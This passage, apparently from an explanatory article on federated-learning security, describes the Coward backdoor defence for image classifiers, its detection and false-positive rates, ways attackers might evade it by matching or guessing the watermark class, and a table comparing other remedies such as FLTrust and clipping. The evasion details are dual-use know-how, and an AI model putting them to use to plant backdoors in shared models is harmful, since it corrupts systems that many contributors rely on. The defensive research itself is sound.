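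Whoever supplies the clean data also decides which contributors count as normal. If one hospital in a federation supplies it, that hospital's own updates will tend to score well, and those from hospitals with different scanners or patients will score worse. An attacker who can alter the clean data controls how much weight each contributor gets.

### Active probing

Li and colleagues assume that the server has no data like the contributors' own, because collecting such data would defeat the purpose of federated learning. Their defence, Coward, therefore uses unrelated images to plant its watermark, a hidden pattern that backdoors tend to erase.

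To protect a model that classifies photographs, the server takes about 1,000 images of handwritten characters and assigns each kind of character to a fixed photograph class. It also distorts 200 of them slightly in a particular way and assigns all of these to one class, say class 8. It trains the shared model briefly on both sets, limiting how far the parameters can move, and sends it to the contributors. When they return their models, the server tests each one on the distorted characters and excludes any contributor whose model puts fewer than 5% of them in class 8.

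The test relies on what Li and colleagues call a collision effect. When they planted two backdoors with different target classes in the same model, one after the other, the second weakened the first much more than ordinary training did. The test doesn't require contributors to resemble one another, so it can work even when most of them are attackers. When attackers made up 70% of the round, Coward caught all of them if they shared a target and 86% if they had different ones. It wrongly flagged 11% to 15% of honest contributors.

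In one test, raising the threshold from 5% to 20% increased the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 13.9% without catching more attackers. Planting the pattern can also reduce accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10 with moderately heterogeneous data, the model's accuracy was 90.5% with Coward and 92.1% with the most accurate other defence.

An attacker can try to preserve the pattern by guessing its class and training a similar one. When attackers changed their guess every round, Coward caught 62.5% of them, down from 100%. Their backdoor then worked 23% of the time, compared with 91% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that the extra pattern also collides with the attacker's own backdoor.

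Li and colleagues also describe how backdoors with the same target class tend to preserve each other, so an attacker might evade Coward more simply if the backdoor targets the same class as the server's pattern. Their main tests did not cover this case, because they used class 0 for the attack and class 8 for the pattern. The server could make such matches less frequent by choosing a new class for the pattern at random in each round. Coward was also designed only for backdoors, and an attacker who just makes the model less accurate may leave the pattern intact.

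### Comparing and combining the remedies

| Remedy | Extra work for the server | Effect on honest contributors | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| History check | Two comparisons per contributor, plus full screening after an alarm | No exclusions without an alarm | Earlier models and a similarity limit |
| FedSurrogate | Comparisons of all pairs, plus a score history | Clears some suspects and keeps part of the others' updates | Honest majority and returning contributors |
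| Norm clipping | One length per contributor | Long updates count for less | A suitable length limit |
| Centred clipping | One distance per contributor | Updates far from the last result count for less | A limit and a sound previous result |
| Median | Finding the middle value of each parameter | Rare values can disappear | Honest majority |
| Graded weights | Almost none beyond the screening | Wrong flags remain but cost less | Suspicion scores and a length limit |
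| FLTrust | One training run, plus one comparison per contributor | Those unlike the clean data lose influence | Clean, representative data |
| Coward | Planting the pattern, then running each model on about 200 images | Those with lopsided data may still be excluded | Unrelated images |

An operator can combine some of these remedies. Suppose full screening runs in 5% of rounds, wrongly flags 31% of honest contributions in those rounds, and cuts their weight from 1 to 0.3 instead of excluding them. An average honest contributor then loses about 0.05 × 0.31 × 0.7 = 1.1% of its influence over the whole training run, compared with 31% if the server screened every round and excluded everyone it flagged. A contributor whose unusual data gets it flagged in every screening loses 3.5% instead of all its influence. Attackers also benefit, because their flagged contributions keep some weight and only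 the history check applies in the other 95% of rounds.
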